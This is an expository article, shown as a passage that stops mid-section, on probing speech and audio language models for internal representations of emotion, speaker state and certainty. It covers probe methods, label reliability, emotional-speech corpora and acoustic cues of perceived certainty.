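# Probing speech models for internal representations of emotion, speaker state and certainty

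## What speech models compute and what a probe measures

Speech models are neural networks that take in recorded speech, produce speech, or do both. Internally, they represent sound as long lists of numbers, which may preserve some of what a voice conveys beyond its words. Researchers test this by probing, which means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of a recording from those numbers, then checking how often it is right on recordings kept out of its training. The properties of interest here are a speaker's emotion, a speaker's temporary state (stress, fatigue, illness, hesitation) and certainty, which covers both how sure a person sounds and how likely the model's own answer is to be correct.

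The subject matters in practice because assistants now answer aloud. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's turn-by-turn voice mode with a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026) reports that the change reached 150 million weekly users. Two months later OpenAI offered the model to outside developers (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). A transcript of a conversation with such a system contains the words on both sides, but not what the model took from the caller's tone or how sure the reply sounded.

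### From sound to hidden states

A three-second recording of someone haltingly saying "I think the train leaves at nine," sampled 16,000 times a second, is a row of 48,000 numbers. A speech encoder is a network that turns this row into a sequence of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The encoder in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) works in two stages. First, seven layers of sliding filters summarise about 25 milliseconds of sound every 20 milliseconds, which gives 49 vectors a second, or just under 150 for the train sentence. These vectors then pass through a Transformer, a stack of layers that each recompute every vector using information from all the others. The smaller version of the model has 12 Transformer layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

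A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs for one moment of audio. For three seconds of speech, the Transformer layers of the smaller model output about 1.4 million numbers in total, and a probe takes its input from these.

Nobody tells wav2vec 2.0 what the words are, let alone the mood. Its training is self-supervised, meaning that the recording itself supplies the right answers. The procedure hides about 49% of the time steps, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden step *t* the network must pick the true sound unit out of 101 candidates. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

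loss(*t*) = −log ( exp(sim(*c*, *q*)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(*c*, *q′*)/κ) )

where *c* is the Transformer's output at that step, *q* is the true unit, *q′* runs over all 101 candidates, sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors and κ is a constant set to 0.1. The 100 wrong candidates come from other hidden moments of the same recording. That detail matters for emotion. A trait that stays constant through the recording, such as a generally weary tone, does little by itself to tell the right candidate from the wrong ones, so the training gives no direct reason to store it. It may still help indirectly, since a tired voice pronounces its vowels differently from an excited one.

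Two later encoders keep most of this design but change the training task. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sorted short slices of the training audio into 100 clusters by their acoustic features, then trained the network to predict the cluster number of each masked slice. They repeated this with 500 clusters formed from the network's own hidden states. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed noise or a second talker into some recordings but still required the cluster numbers of the original speech, so the network has to separate the main speaker from other sounds. Hsu and colleagues list emotion and hesitation among the things a faithful representation of speech should include. But their training task has no labels for either, so whether the hidden states contain them has to be tested.

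Asking whether a speech model encodes emotion also requires specifying a layer, because different layers encode different information. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, call the output of the filters layer 0 and the output of the *l*-th Transformer layer layer *l*. In wav2vec 2.0, they found acoustic detail in the shallow layers, followed by speech sounds, word identity and then some word meaning, after which the deeper layers become more similar to the input again.

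Many newer systems start from a different kind of encoder, the front half of OpenAI's Whisper. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio with accompanying transcripts, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025). It was trained to predict the words, so any information it keeps about tone is a by-product.

### Models that answer and models that speak

Older voice assistants use one program to transcribe the caller, a text model to write a reply, and a third program to read the reply aloud. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moshi* that this process loses emotion and accent, because only text passes from one program to the next. A probe for tone on the text model could therefore detect only what can be inferred from the words.

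An audio language model removes that bottleneck by connecting an encoder to a language model through a projector. The projector converts the encoder's vectors to the size and form the language model takes as input, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the text vectors. In Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, the projector is a single linear map from vectors of 1,280 numbers to vectors of 4,096. Hidden states now arise in more places: in the encoder's layers, at the projector's output, and in every layer of the language model, both at the positions of the incoming audio and at each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates.

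Successive Qwen Omni models produce fewer vectors per second of audio. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an audio language model whose encoder, initialised from Whisper, produces one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds, or about 75 for the train sentence. Its successor, described in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), has a newly trained encoder that produces one vector every 80 milliseconds. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the interval is 160 milliseconds, which gives about 19 vectors for the same sentence. At that rate, one vector can span a short syllable, and it combines a brief catch in the voice with the sounds around it.

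These Qwen-Omni models also speak, using two linked networks. The Thinker, which is the language model, writes the text of the reply, and the Talker produces the sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives both the Thinker's words and its hidden states. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* explains that speech has to start before the text is complete, so the Talker needs advance information about the content's "tone and attitude", which the hidden states carry implicitly. Something inside the model, such as its confidence, could therefore affect how the voice sounds without appearing in the words.

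In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's hidden states for text. It receives the text itself, along with the hidden states for audio and images. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* argues that for textual content, the chosen tokens carry effectively the same information as the hidden states. That is reasonable for the content of a sentence but doubtful for the model's confidence, since the same words can come out whether the model gave them a probability of 95% or 40%. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists similar inputs for that model's Talker: earlier text, multimodal representations and the text of the current turn.

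Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, uses a single main network for listening and speaking. A codec, a program that compresses sound, turns each 80 milliseconds of audio into eight codes from lists of 2,048. At each 80-millisecond step, the main network takes in the latest codes for the user's voice and for Moshi's own voice, along with a running text of Moshi's words, which Défossez and colleagues call the Inner Monologue. From the resulting hidden state, the model produces the next piece of text and then, through a smaller network, the codes for the next slice of its speech. The model keeps listening while it talks, so the conversation isn't divided into turns. Unlike an encoder's hidden state, Moshi's draws on two voices, so a researcher who finds anger in it must still establish whether the anger is in the user's voice or Moshi's.

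### The probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model *f* that maps an input *x* to an output and computes a representation of *x* at layer *l*. A probe *g* is a separate classifier, trained on its own set of labelled examples to predict a property *z* from that representation. The score depends on the probe and those examples as well as on the model.

For emotion in a recording, the usual recipe has two steps. A recording yields *T* hidden states at layer *l*, written h(1) to h(*T*), and recordings differ in length. Averaging over time gives one vector of fixed size:

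h = ( h(1) + h(2) + … + h(*T*) ) / *T*

The probe then computes

p = softmax( W h + b )

W is a table of weights with one row for each emotion, and b holds one extra number per emotion. W h + b gives each emotion a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Fitting the probe means choosing the W and b that minimize the average −log p over the training recordings, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label, usually with a penalty on large weights. For seven emotions and the smaller wav2vec 2.0, the probe has 5,383 adjustable numbers, while the model has 95 million.

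The model's weights stay frozen while the probe learns. If they changed, a good score might only show that the model can learn to recognise emotion, whereas the probe is meant to test what the model's hidden states already contain.

Averaging discards the order of events. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) average over whole recordings in *Heard but Not Heeded* and note that this may matter for laughter. Averaging hidden states loses less than averaging raw sound would, because each hidden state already contains information from the surrounding sound. When timing matters, one can average over a shorter stretch, as Pasad and colleagues do for single words.

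For example, suppose that hidden states have only two numbers and that there are two emotions, angry and calm. Four training recordings have averages of (3, 1) and (4, 2) for the angry ones and (1, 1) and (0, 2) for the calm ones. The first number is above 2 in the angry recordings and below 2 in the calm ones, while the second takes the same values in both groups. With a suitable penalty, fitting gives the second number a weight of zero, so the angry score is the first number minus 2 and the calm score is 2 minus the first number.

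Suppose a new recording has three hidden states, (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4). Their average is (3, 2). The angry score is 1 and the calm score is −1, so the probability of "angry" is *e* / (*e* + 1/*e*), or about 0.88. The probe has found a direction in the space of hidden states along which angry and calm recordings differ. A real probe does the same with hundreds of dimensions. With that many, it can also pick up accidental differences in the data, such as who was speaking, so probe results need controls.

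### Decodable and used

If the toy model has one more layer, which produces its reply from the second number alone, the probe still sorts every training recording correctly. Changing the first number of the new recording from 3 to 1 lowers the probe's probability of "angry" from 0.88 to 0.12 but leaves the model's reply unchanged. Emotion is decodable from this model, because a probe can read it from the hidden states, but the model does not use it, because changing it there does not affect the output.

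Real probes have the same limitation. The model and the probe are trained at different times and for different purposes, and Belinkov stresses that the probe's score does not show what the rest of the model does with the property. The experiments he reviews, all on text models, gave mixed results. In one, researchers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers removed grammatical properties that probes could read well, and the model's performance did not necessarily drop much.

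A probe can identify speaking style from an audio language model's activations more accurately than the model does when asked. Koduru and colleagues used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. A probe on the last layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model identified the style of about 79% of recordings. When the researchers asked the model to describe the tone, its answer matched the style in 20% of cases. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because the model answered in free text that the researchers sorted by keyword, whereas the probe was trained on the exact seven labels. But differences in vocabulary alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

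When a linear probe fails, the model may still represent the property in a form that no single weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden states reveals. Evidence that the model uses a property has to come from intervention, which means altering the hidden states and observing the output. This can be done by ablation (setting chosen parts to zero) or steering (pushing them in one direction).

### Whose emotion, and whose certainty

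Everyday talk about an "emotional" voice model runs together several things that can vary independently. Certainty divides along the same lines.

| Where it is | Emotion | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's mind | What the speaker feels | How sure the speaker is |
| The listeners' judgement | The emotion they hear in the speaker's voice | How sure the speaker sounds to them |
| The model's hidden states | Information about the speaker's emotion | Information about how sure the speaker sounds |
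| The model's voice | The emotion listeners hear in the generated speech | How sure the generated speech sounds |
| The model's experience, if it has any | A feeling of its own | A feeling of being sure |

Someone who haltingly says "I think the train leaves at nine" may know the timetable by heart and just be tired, but listeners judge the speaker unsure. A probe trained on those listeners' labels can at best recover their judgement from the hidden states, because the data don't record what the speaker knew. The assistant may then reply in a bright, firm voice, whatever its hidden states contain about the speaker's hesitation.

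Studies of certainty can also measure internal confidence, which has no counterpart for emotion. Internal confidence is a number computed from a model's hidden states or output probabilities that predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. It concerns the assistant's reply about the train, whereas a probe for perceived certainty concerns how certain the caller sounds. It is also easier to check, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a listener's judgment. An assistant could have low internal confidence and still sound certain, so the two need to be measured separately.

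Probes give direct evidence about a model's hidden states. With the right labels and interventions, they can also help connect those states to what listeners hear in either speaker's voice. They don't show whether the model feels anything, since a classifier can also detect sadness from a spectrogram, a plot of the frequencies in a recording, and the plot has no feelings.

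## Choosing labels for emotion, speaker state and certainty

A probe learns to predict its labels, whatever they record. The label "angry" may mean that the speaker felt angry, that a researcher asked an actor to sound angry, or that three of five strangers chose the word from a list after hearing the clip. A probe trained on any of these can score well, but each score supports a different claim about the model.

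### Categories and rating scales

One of the two main forms of emotion label is the category, a word that listeners choose from a list. For MSP-Podcast, a corpus (collection of labelled recordings) of podcast speech, the options are anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt, neutral and "other". According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), listeners can also choose from 17 secondary emotions, including frustration, amusement and confusion, and at least five people judge each clip.

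Rating scales replace emotion words with numbers, usually for three qualities: valence (how negative or positive the speaker sounds), arousal (how calm or energetic) and dominance (how weak or in control). The target is the mean rating over all listeners, as in *Representation learning through cross-modal conditional teacher-student training for speech emotion recognition* (2021). The probe needs only one weighted sum per scale, w · h + b, while a category probe needs one per emotion.

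The choice of labels affects what a probe's score can show. Anger and sadness are both negative, but anger usually has much higher arousal. A probe that detects only vocal energy can therefore separate angry clips from sad ones and do fairly well on a category test, even if the hidden states contain no information about whether the speaker sounds pleased. Separate scores for valence and arousal would show that the valence information is missing.

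Listeners often disagree, whichever form they use. For categories, the usual measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of listener pairs who choose the same category and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives a kappa of 0.23 for MSP-Podcast and 0.48 for IEMOCAP, a corpus of acted dialogue. If chance agreement were 20%, two listeners would agree on about 38% of the podcast clips and 58% of the acted ones. The raters did not agree on a category for 19% of the clips in MSP-Podcast and 25% in IEMOCAP. A study that needs one category per clip has to drop these, so it tests its probe on the clearer clips.

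Agreement on the scales is mostly low too. In MSP-Podcast, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also suits numerical ratings, is 0.27 for arousal, 0.33 for valence and 0.21 for dominance. But a mean can be fairly reliable even when the individuals behind it are not. If one listener's ratings have reliability *r*, the mean of *k* listeners has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) reports both quantities for ratings of how intense an actor's emotion was: 0.22 for a single listener and 0.74 for the mean of ten, as the formula predicts. *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) reports that an average of 6.9 people judged each clip in one test set of MSP-Podcast. If we treat the alphas as single-listener reliabilities, the formula gives roughly 0.65 for mean dominance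 and 0.77 for mean valence. Labels this reliable are good enough to train a probe on, though they limit how high its score can go.

The mean also discards information. A clip that half the listeners find very negative and half find very positive gets the same valence as one that everybody finds neutral. A single number per clip also can't capture a speaker's change from calm to shouting. *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 70 hours of conversation with emotion ratings that run continuously throughout each recording. Researchers can match these ratings to hidden states moment by moment, without averaging over the whole clip.

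### What repeated sentences buy

For RAVDESS, Livingstone and Russo hired 24 professional actors in Toronto to speak two sentences, one about kids talking by the door and the other about dogs sitting by it. Each actor spoke both sentences in eight emotional tones (neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted). They spoke every tone except neutral at both normal and strong intensity, and repeated each version once. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* reports 60 spoken utterances per actor, which makes 1,440 in total.

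Every sentence occurs in every emotion, so the words don't indicate the label. A classifier given only the transcript could do no better than name the same emotion every time, which would be right for 8 of an actor's 60 recordings, or 13%. Any accuracy above that has to come from the sound. The Emotional Speech Dataset (ESD) also repeats its sentences across its five emotional conditions. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) used 98,202 spoken words from nine ESD speakers. The Expresso recordings that Koduru and colleagues used to probe Qwen2-Audio for speaking style also repeat sentences across styles.

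In ordinary speech, the words can reveal the speaker's emotion. Somebody who says "I'm so sorry, I only just heard" probably sounds sad, but the words alone would suggest sadness. Pasad and colleagues found that some layers of wav2vec 2.0 contain word identity and some information about word meaning, so a probe on those layers could score well on emotion in natural speech without using tone.

Acted speech has the opposite weakness, because its labels record what the actor was trying to express, which listeners may not hear. For RAVDESS, Livingstone and Russo gave actors as long as they needed to work themselves into each emotion, then collected ten judgements of every clip from a pool of 247 listeners. From the voice alone, listeners named the intended emotion 62% of the time, counting calm and neutral as interchangeable. They recognised strong anger in 91% of judgements but happiness at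 normal intensity in only 29%, compared with 80% when they could also see the face. So for much of the mildly happy speech, the label "happy" describes what the actor was told to express better than it describes how the clip sounds. A probe that beats the listeners on those clips may be using a cue that people miss or an accident of the recording.

Individuals seem to have fairly stable ideas of what an emotion sounds and looks like, and those ideas differ, so not all of the disagreement is carelessness. Livingstone and Russo asked 72 other people to judge the same set of clips twice. For speech, their first and second answers agreed with a kappa of 0.70 at normal intensity and 0.76 at strong intensity, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 between different people. All four figures include clips with video.

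*More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) classes IEMOCAP as acted, since its performers play out scripted and improvised scenes in pairs, though it is usually described as comparatively natural. Six annotators labelled the entire corpus, so their personal habits can strongly influence the labels. The final release of MSP-Podcast is far larger and contains speech that nobody performed for the corpus (*The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, 2025). It still isn't a random sample of how people talk, because its makers used machine-learning models to search podcasts for emotional passages.

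| Corpus | Speech | Size | Speakers | Agreement on category (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS, speech part | Acted, two fixed sentences | 1,440 clips | 24 | 0.41 at normal intensity, 0.52 at strong (voice only) |
| IEMOCAP | Acted, scripted and improvised dialogue | 12 hours, 10,039 clips | 10 | 0.48 |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts | 409 hours | More than 3,641 | 0.23 |

The kappas are only roughly comparable because the lists of emotions differ, but natural speech is clearly harder to label. It is also harder to classify. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) used spontaneous speech from speakers who were not in the training data. The entry described in *developing a top tier framework in naturalistic conditions challenge* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) outperformed more than 95% of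 the submissions with a macro-F1 just above 0.4. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that category. Macro-F1 is the average over categories, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. A probe's 80% accuracy on acted sentences would therefore tell us little about its accuracy on a podcast.

Repeated sentences are better for testing whether hidden states contain information about tone of voice at all. Natural speech is needed to test whether that information is still there in ordinary talk. A probe can rely on who is speaking with either material, so separate controls for speaker identity are required.

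### Stress, sleepiness and depression

Listeners can try to identify an emotion from a short clip. Labels for speaker state often come from outside the recording and can be only weakly related to how the speaker sounds.

Stress labels may be based on when the speech was recorded. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes the MuSE corpus, for which 28 University of Michigan students each recorded two sessions of about 45 minutes, one during final exams and one after. All speech from the first session counts as stressed and all speech from the second as unstressed. These labels would be wrong for a well-prepared student who was relaxed during exams, or for one who was tense afterwards while waiting for grades. The sessions also used different videos and questions to prompt the speech, so a probe may be able to tell them apart by vocabulary.

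Sleepiness labels can mix how sleepy speakers felt with how sleepy they seemed to others. The SLEEP corpus contains 16,462 recordings from 915 people, and its label averages the speaker's own rating with later ratings by observers, all on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. *DeepSpectrumLite* makes this a yes-or-no task by counting only averages above 7.5 out of 9 as sleepy. A speaker who answers 9 but whom the observers rate at 5 would average 7 or less and count as "not sleepy". A probe trained on these labels predicts a blend of felt and observed sleepiness, and its score doesn't show how well it predicts either one.

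For depression, the label is often a questionnaire result, which is not a clinical diagnosis. In DAIC-WOZ, a corpus of clinical interviews, 189 participants have a score on the PHQ-8, an eight-question symptom questionnaire. Of these, 56 count as depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would be right for 70% of participants. The score describes the person rather than any particular moment of speech, so cutting an interview into a hundred clips produces a hundred copies of one label. However many clips a study uses, it has at most 189 independent examples. *Word-Aligned Prosody* shows a risk for this kind of work, since it found that the prosody of individual words reflected who was speaking more than how severe the person's depression was.

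### How sure speakers are and how sure they sound

Unlike most speaker states, certainty has a study that collected both the speaker's own judgment and listeners' judgments of the same recordings, *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (Pon-Barry and Shieber, 2011). Pon-Barry and Shieber wanted sentences with nearly the same words but different degrees of certainty. Asking people to sound unsure would have produced acting, so they had speakers make choices under time pressure.

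A speaker first saw a sentence with a gap, such as "Take the red line to ___", which answered a question about public transport in Boston. The speaker could read it for as long as they liked, then pressed a key to see two stations as options. A beep sounded 1.5 seconds later, and the speaker had to read the full sentence aloud with the better option in the gap. A second set of items asked for the right word in a sentence, with rare options such as "spoffish", and for five of these items none of the options fitted well. Because the speaker had already read the rest of the sentence, the researchers knew which word had caused any doubt.

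Twenty speakers recorded 30 items each, which gave 600 utterances. After each one, the speaker rated their own certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners, who didn't know which word had filled the gap, rated on the same scale how certain the speaker sounded. Agreement among the listeners was moderate (kappa 0.45), and the mean of their ratings served as the perceived certainty.

The two measures matched poorly. Speakers rated their own certainty at 2.6 on average, while listeners rated it at 3.5. The correlation was 0.42, so perceived certainty accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the speakers' own ratings. Listeners rated 41% of utterances more than one point above the speaker's rating, and 8% more than one point below. Pon-Barry and Shieber noticed that some people talked like radio broadcasters however unsure they felt, while others sounded meek even when they were confident.

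A probe trained on listeners' ratings would reproduce such misjudgements. Training on speakers' self-ratings is possible but harder. A decision tree using 20 measurements of pitch, loudness and timing could tell whether speakers had rated themselves certain or uncertain in 66% of cases, against 52% for always choosing the more common answer. A rule that ignored the voice and assumed that people feel certain when they are right reached 72%. People may misreport how sure they were, but their self-ratings are closer to their state of mind than a stranger's impression is.

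Perceived certainty was easier to predict. The same 20 measurements classified utterances as certain, neutral or uncertain with 69% accuracy on speakers outside the training data. Always choosing the most common class gave 56%, and a model that used only facts about the words, such as length and frequency, gave 51%. Accuracy rose to 75% when the researchers took some measurements from the word in the gap and others from the rest of the sentence.

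Prosody also helped show which word in a sentence caused the doubt. Pon-Barry and Shieber took 43 utterances that had sounded uncertain and had a model choose the cause of the uncertainty from two words in each, the one that had filled the gap and a control word of similar length. The model was right 67% of the time without prosody, 86% with prosody alone, and 91% when the prosody of the candidate word was added to the other features. These percentages stand for 29, 37 and 39 correct answers, so the difference between 86% and 91% is two utterances. The 91% is also the best result from nine combinations of features, so it is probably an overestimate. The gain of ten utterances over the model without prosody is stronger evidence, and it gives a practical reason to probe hidden states at the doubtful word as well as averaging over the whole sentence.

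### What makes a voice sound certain

In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Brennan and Williams studied people answering trivia questions and the listeners who judged how confident they sounded. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, in their review *From Delays to Densities* (2024), credit that work with linking confidence to faster speech and falling pitch, both in how people speak and in what listeners hear. But in recordings of real speakers, these features change together. An unsure speaker may slow down, pause and raise their pitch at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell which one listeners are responding to.

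Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, got around this with a method called reverse correlation. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs of recordings. Both recordings in a pair contained the same meaningless word in the same voice, but software had changed their pitch, loudness and duration at random. In one session the listener chose the recording that sounded more certain, and in another session, a week apart, the one that sounded more dishonest. For each feature *x* and each moment *t* within the word, the researchers then computed

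k(*t*) = mean of *x*(*t*) in the less reliable-sounding recordings − mean of *x*(*t*) in the more reliable-sounding ones

where "reliable" stands for certain in one task and honest in the other. If pitch at some moment has no influence on the choice, its random variations cancel out and k(*t*) stays close to zero. If it does have an influence, a difference builds up over hundreds of pairs, without the researchers having to guess in advance what doubt sounds like.

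Words sounded more certain when they were shorter, louder (especially at the beginning) and steadier in pitch and timing, and when their pitch fell towards the end. Average pitch had no reliable effect on the judgements, yet when 40 other French speakers were later asked directly, they tended to say that speakers who are certain have lower voices. People's beliefs about how confident voices sound may be a poor guide to how they judge those voices.

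The pattern for honesty was almost the same. Listeners did the two tasks a week apart, and their choices for a pair matched across tasks 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were not much more consistent within a single task. When the same pair came up twice, they repeated their choice 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty. A probe trained on perceived certainty may therefore detect perceived honesty nearly as well, and its accuracy alone would not show which label fits better.

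Context can separate judgements of certainty from judgements of honesty. Goupil and colleagues applied the patterns they had found to eight meaningless words from the first experiment and played the results to two further groups of 20. The first group believed that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, and 17 of the 20 rated the firm-sounding versions as more certain. The second group believed that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of them thought the hesitant-sounding versions were lies, seven thought the firm ones were, and five showed no clear preference. In the certainty task, groups of 22 English and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French responded much as the French listeners had, and 12 people with other first languages brought the total number of listeners to 115. Single meaningless words lack many features of ordinary speech,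 though, including pauses between words and fillers such as "uh" and "um".

Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation*, tested those filled pauses in whole sentences using a text-to-speech system trained on 25 unscripted monologues by one Irish speaker, so that its hesitations would sound natural. They took eight sentences beginning with "I think" and generated three versions of each, with no "uh", an "uh" at the start, and an "uh" in the middle. They produced every version at three pitch levels and three speeds, making 216 recordings. Thirty-five people rated the recordings on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident", and the analysis included 34 of these raters.

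The filled pause had the largest effect, and an "uh" in the middle of the sentence sounded more hesitant than one at the start. Faster speech and lower pitch both sounded more confident. The effects largely added up, so a fast, low-pitched sentence without a filled pause sounded most confident, and a slow, high-pitched one with an "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. However, lowering the pitch from medium to low made a difference only when there was no filled pause. The ranking of the effects also depends on the settings, since measured speed varied only from 3.24 to 3.84 syllables a second and might have mattered more over a wider range.

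Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues (2019), in *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis*, had found that cues added up in a similar way in a simpler setting. A synthetic robot voice named fruit and vegetables in German, and 36 students rated how uncertain each answer sounded. Rising pitch and an "äh" both made the robot sound less sure. The effect of silence was unclear. Waiting four seconds before the answer, instead of the usual one, did not significantly increase perceived uncertainty when there was already an "äh".

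### Recognising hesitancy in recorded answers

Newer work on hesitancy uses less controlled speech. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,427 webcam videos in which 300 people in Canada answer questions about their habits, including one about something they had been putting off. Trained annotators marked the stretches in which a speaker seemed ambivalent or hesitant. These last 4.3 seconds on average and make up about 17% of the material.

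These labels have several weaknesses for a voice probe. The annotators merged ambivalence (having mixed feelings about something) with hesitancy, because the two look alike in practice. They also considered faces, posture and words, so a label can depend on a glance away from the camera that can't be heard. Only one annotator labelled each video, except for a sample of around ten that all three labelled. On that sample, agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for whether hesitancy or ambivalence occurred at all and 0.41 for when it occurred.

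In the dataset's first tests, González-González and colleagues trained models to label individual video frames. Audio alone reached a macro-F1 of 0.466, only slightly above the 0.446 from answering "no" for every frame. Text alone reached 0.550. The audio features came from a general sound-recognition network rather than a modern speech encoder.

*Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) trained a network on the outputs of two frozen models, wav2vec 2.0 and a text model. The network classified whole videos of unseen speakers for ambivalence or hesitancy with 72% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.702. Always answering "yes" would give 61% accuracy. Because the network also had the transcript, the result doesn't establish that the hidden states of wav2vec 2.0 contain information about hesitancy.

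In preliminary experiments for *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026) found that features from self-supervised speech models brought no improvement. Their own system, which combined general audio measurements with text, had a macro-F1 of 0.705. This fell to 0.636 when they added 18 measurements of pauses, pitch, loudness and voice quality that earlier studies had connected with doubt. The added measurements were part of a slightly better system, at 0.710, only when combined with features drawn from the text and the type of question. The researchers suspect that the prosodic measurements are noisy in five-second windows and repeat what the general audio features already contain. Cues that work in the laboratory, where the same sentence is repeated, may be much less useful when 300 people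 talk about different things through different microphones.

### Measuring the cues

Checking a certainty probe against simpler acoustic measurements requires defining those measurements. Martins and colleagues count any silence of at least 0.15 seconds as a pause, and any over 0.5 seconds as a long one. They estimate the syllable count from loudness peaks separated by dips of at least 2 decibels. To measure whether pitch rises or falls at the end, they take the slope of the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, over the last 30% of the voiced sound. Pon-Barry and Shieber express pitch and loudness relative to each speaker's own average, so that a naturally deep or loud voice doesn't count as a sign of confidence.

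Findings conflict most on mean pitch. Kirkland and colleagues found that lower voices sound more confident, Goupil and colleagues found no reliable effect, and Pon-Barry and Shieber found a correlation of only 0.03 between mean pitch and perceived certainty. Studies of how confident speakers actually talk also disagree, and Stokes and colleagues cite one that found lower pitch and another that found higher pitch. A rise in pitch at the end of some sentences may explain part of the conflict. Kirkland and colleagues set the average pitch of each sentence but not its shape, and they note that their system may sometimes have raised the average by adding a final rise. Listeners could then have responded to the rise, which Goupil and colleagues varied separately from mean pitch.

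| Cue | How to measure it | What sounds more certain | Where findings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent pauses | Total length of silences, or their number per second | Fewer and shorter pauses | The strongest cue for Pon-Barry and Shieber (correlation −0.64 for total silence); unclear for a delay before the answer in Bellinghausen and colleagues |
| Filled pauses | Presence and position of "uh" or "um", checked by ear because automatic transcripts can be unreliable | No filler | The strongest cue for Kirkland and colleagues; not clearly stronger than rising pitch for Bellinghausen and colleagues |
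| Speech rate | Syllables per second | Faster speech | Clear effects in Goupil and colleagues and Kirkland and colleagues; a correlation of only 0.09 in Pon-Barry and Shieber |
| Pitch at the end | Slope of the fundamental frequency over the final voiced part | Falling pitch | Goupil and colleagues and Bellinghausen and colleagues agree; Kirkland and colleagues did not control it |
| Mean pitch | Average fundamental frequency, relative to the speaker's norm | Disputed | Lower for Kirkland and colleagues; no reliable effect for Goupil and colleagues or Pon-Barry and Shieber |
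| Pitch variability | Standard deviation or range of the fundamental frequency | Steadier pitch | Clear in Goupil and colleagues; weak for range and absent for standard deviation in Pon-Barry and Shieber |
| Loudness | Average energy of the sound wave, overall and at each moment | A louder beginning | Stokes and colleagues cite work that favours louder speech in general; average loudness had no reliable effect in Goupil and colleagues or Pon-Barry and Shieber |

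## Probing a speech encoder layer by layer

A researcher who has labelled recordings still has to decide which hidden states to probe. A speech encoder with 12 Transformer layers produces 13 sets of hidden states for each recording, counting the output of its filters as layer 0. In layer-wise probing, the researcher runs the same test on each set and compares the scores.

### The procedure

The first step is to run each recording through the frozen encoder and save the hidden states of every layer. Labels for particular moments must line up with the vectors for those moments. Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed Google's Gemma-4-12B, a language model that processes sound without a separate speech encoder. They checked that the model produced one vector for every 40 milliseconds of a recording, because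 a mismatch would have attached labels to the wrong sounds. They also gave the model no written instruction, because information from the instruction could have entered the hidden states for the audio.

For a property of the whole recording, the usual choice is to average each layer's hidden states over time, which gives the probe nothing extra to learn. The weakness of averaging is that brief events count for little. A 0.3-second "uh" in a three-second recording supplies about a tenth of the vectors, and so a tenth of the average. Attentive pooling gives each moment a learned weight instead:

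a(*t*) = exp( u · h(*t*) ) / Σ exp( u · h(*s*) )

h = a(1) h(1) + a(2) h(2) + … + a(*T*) h(*T*)

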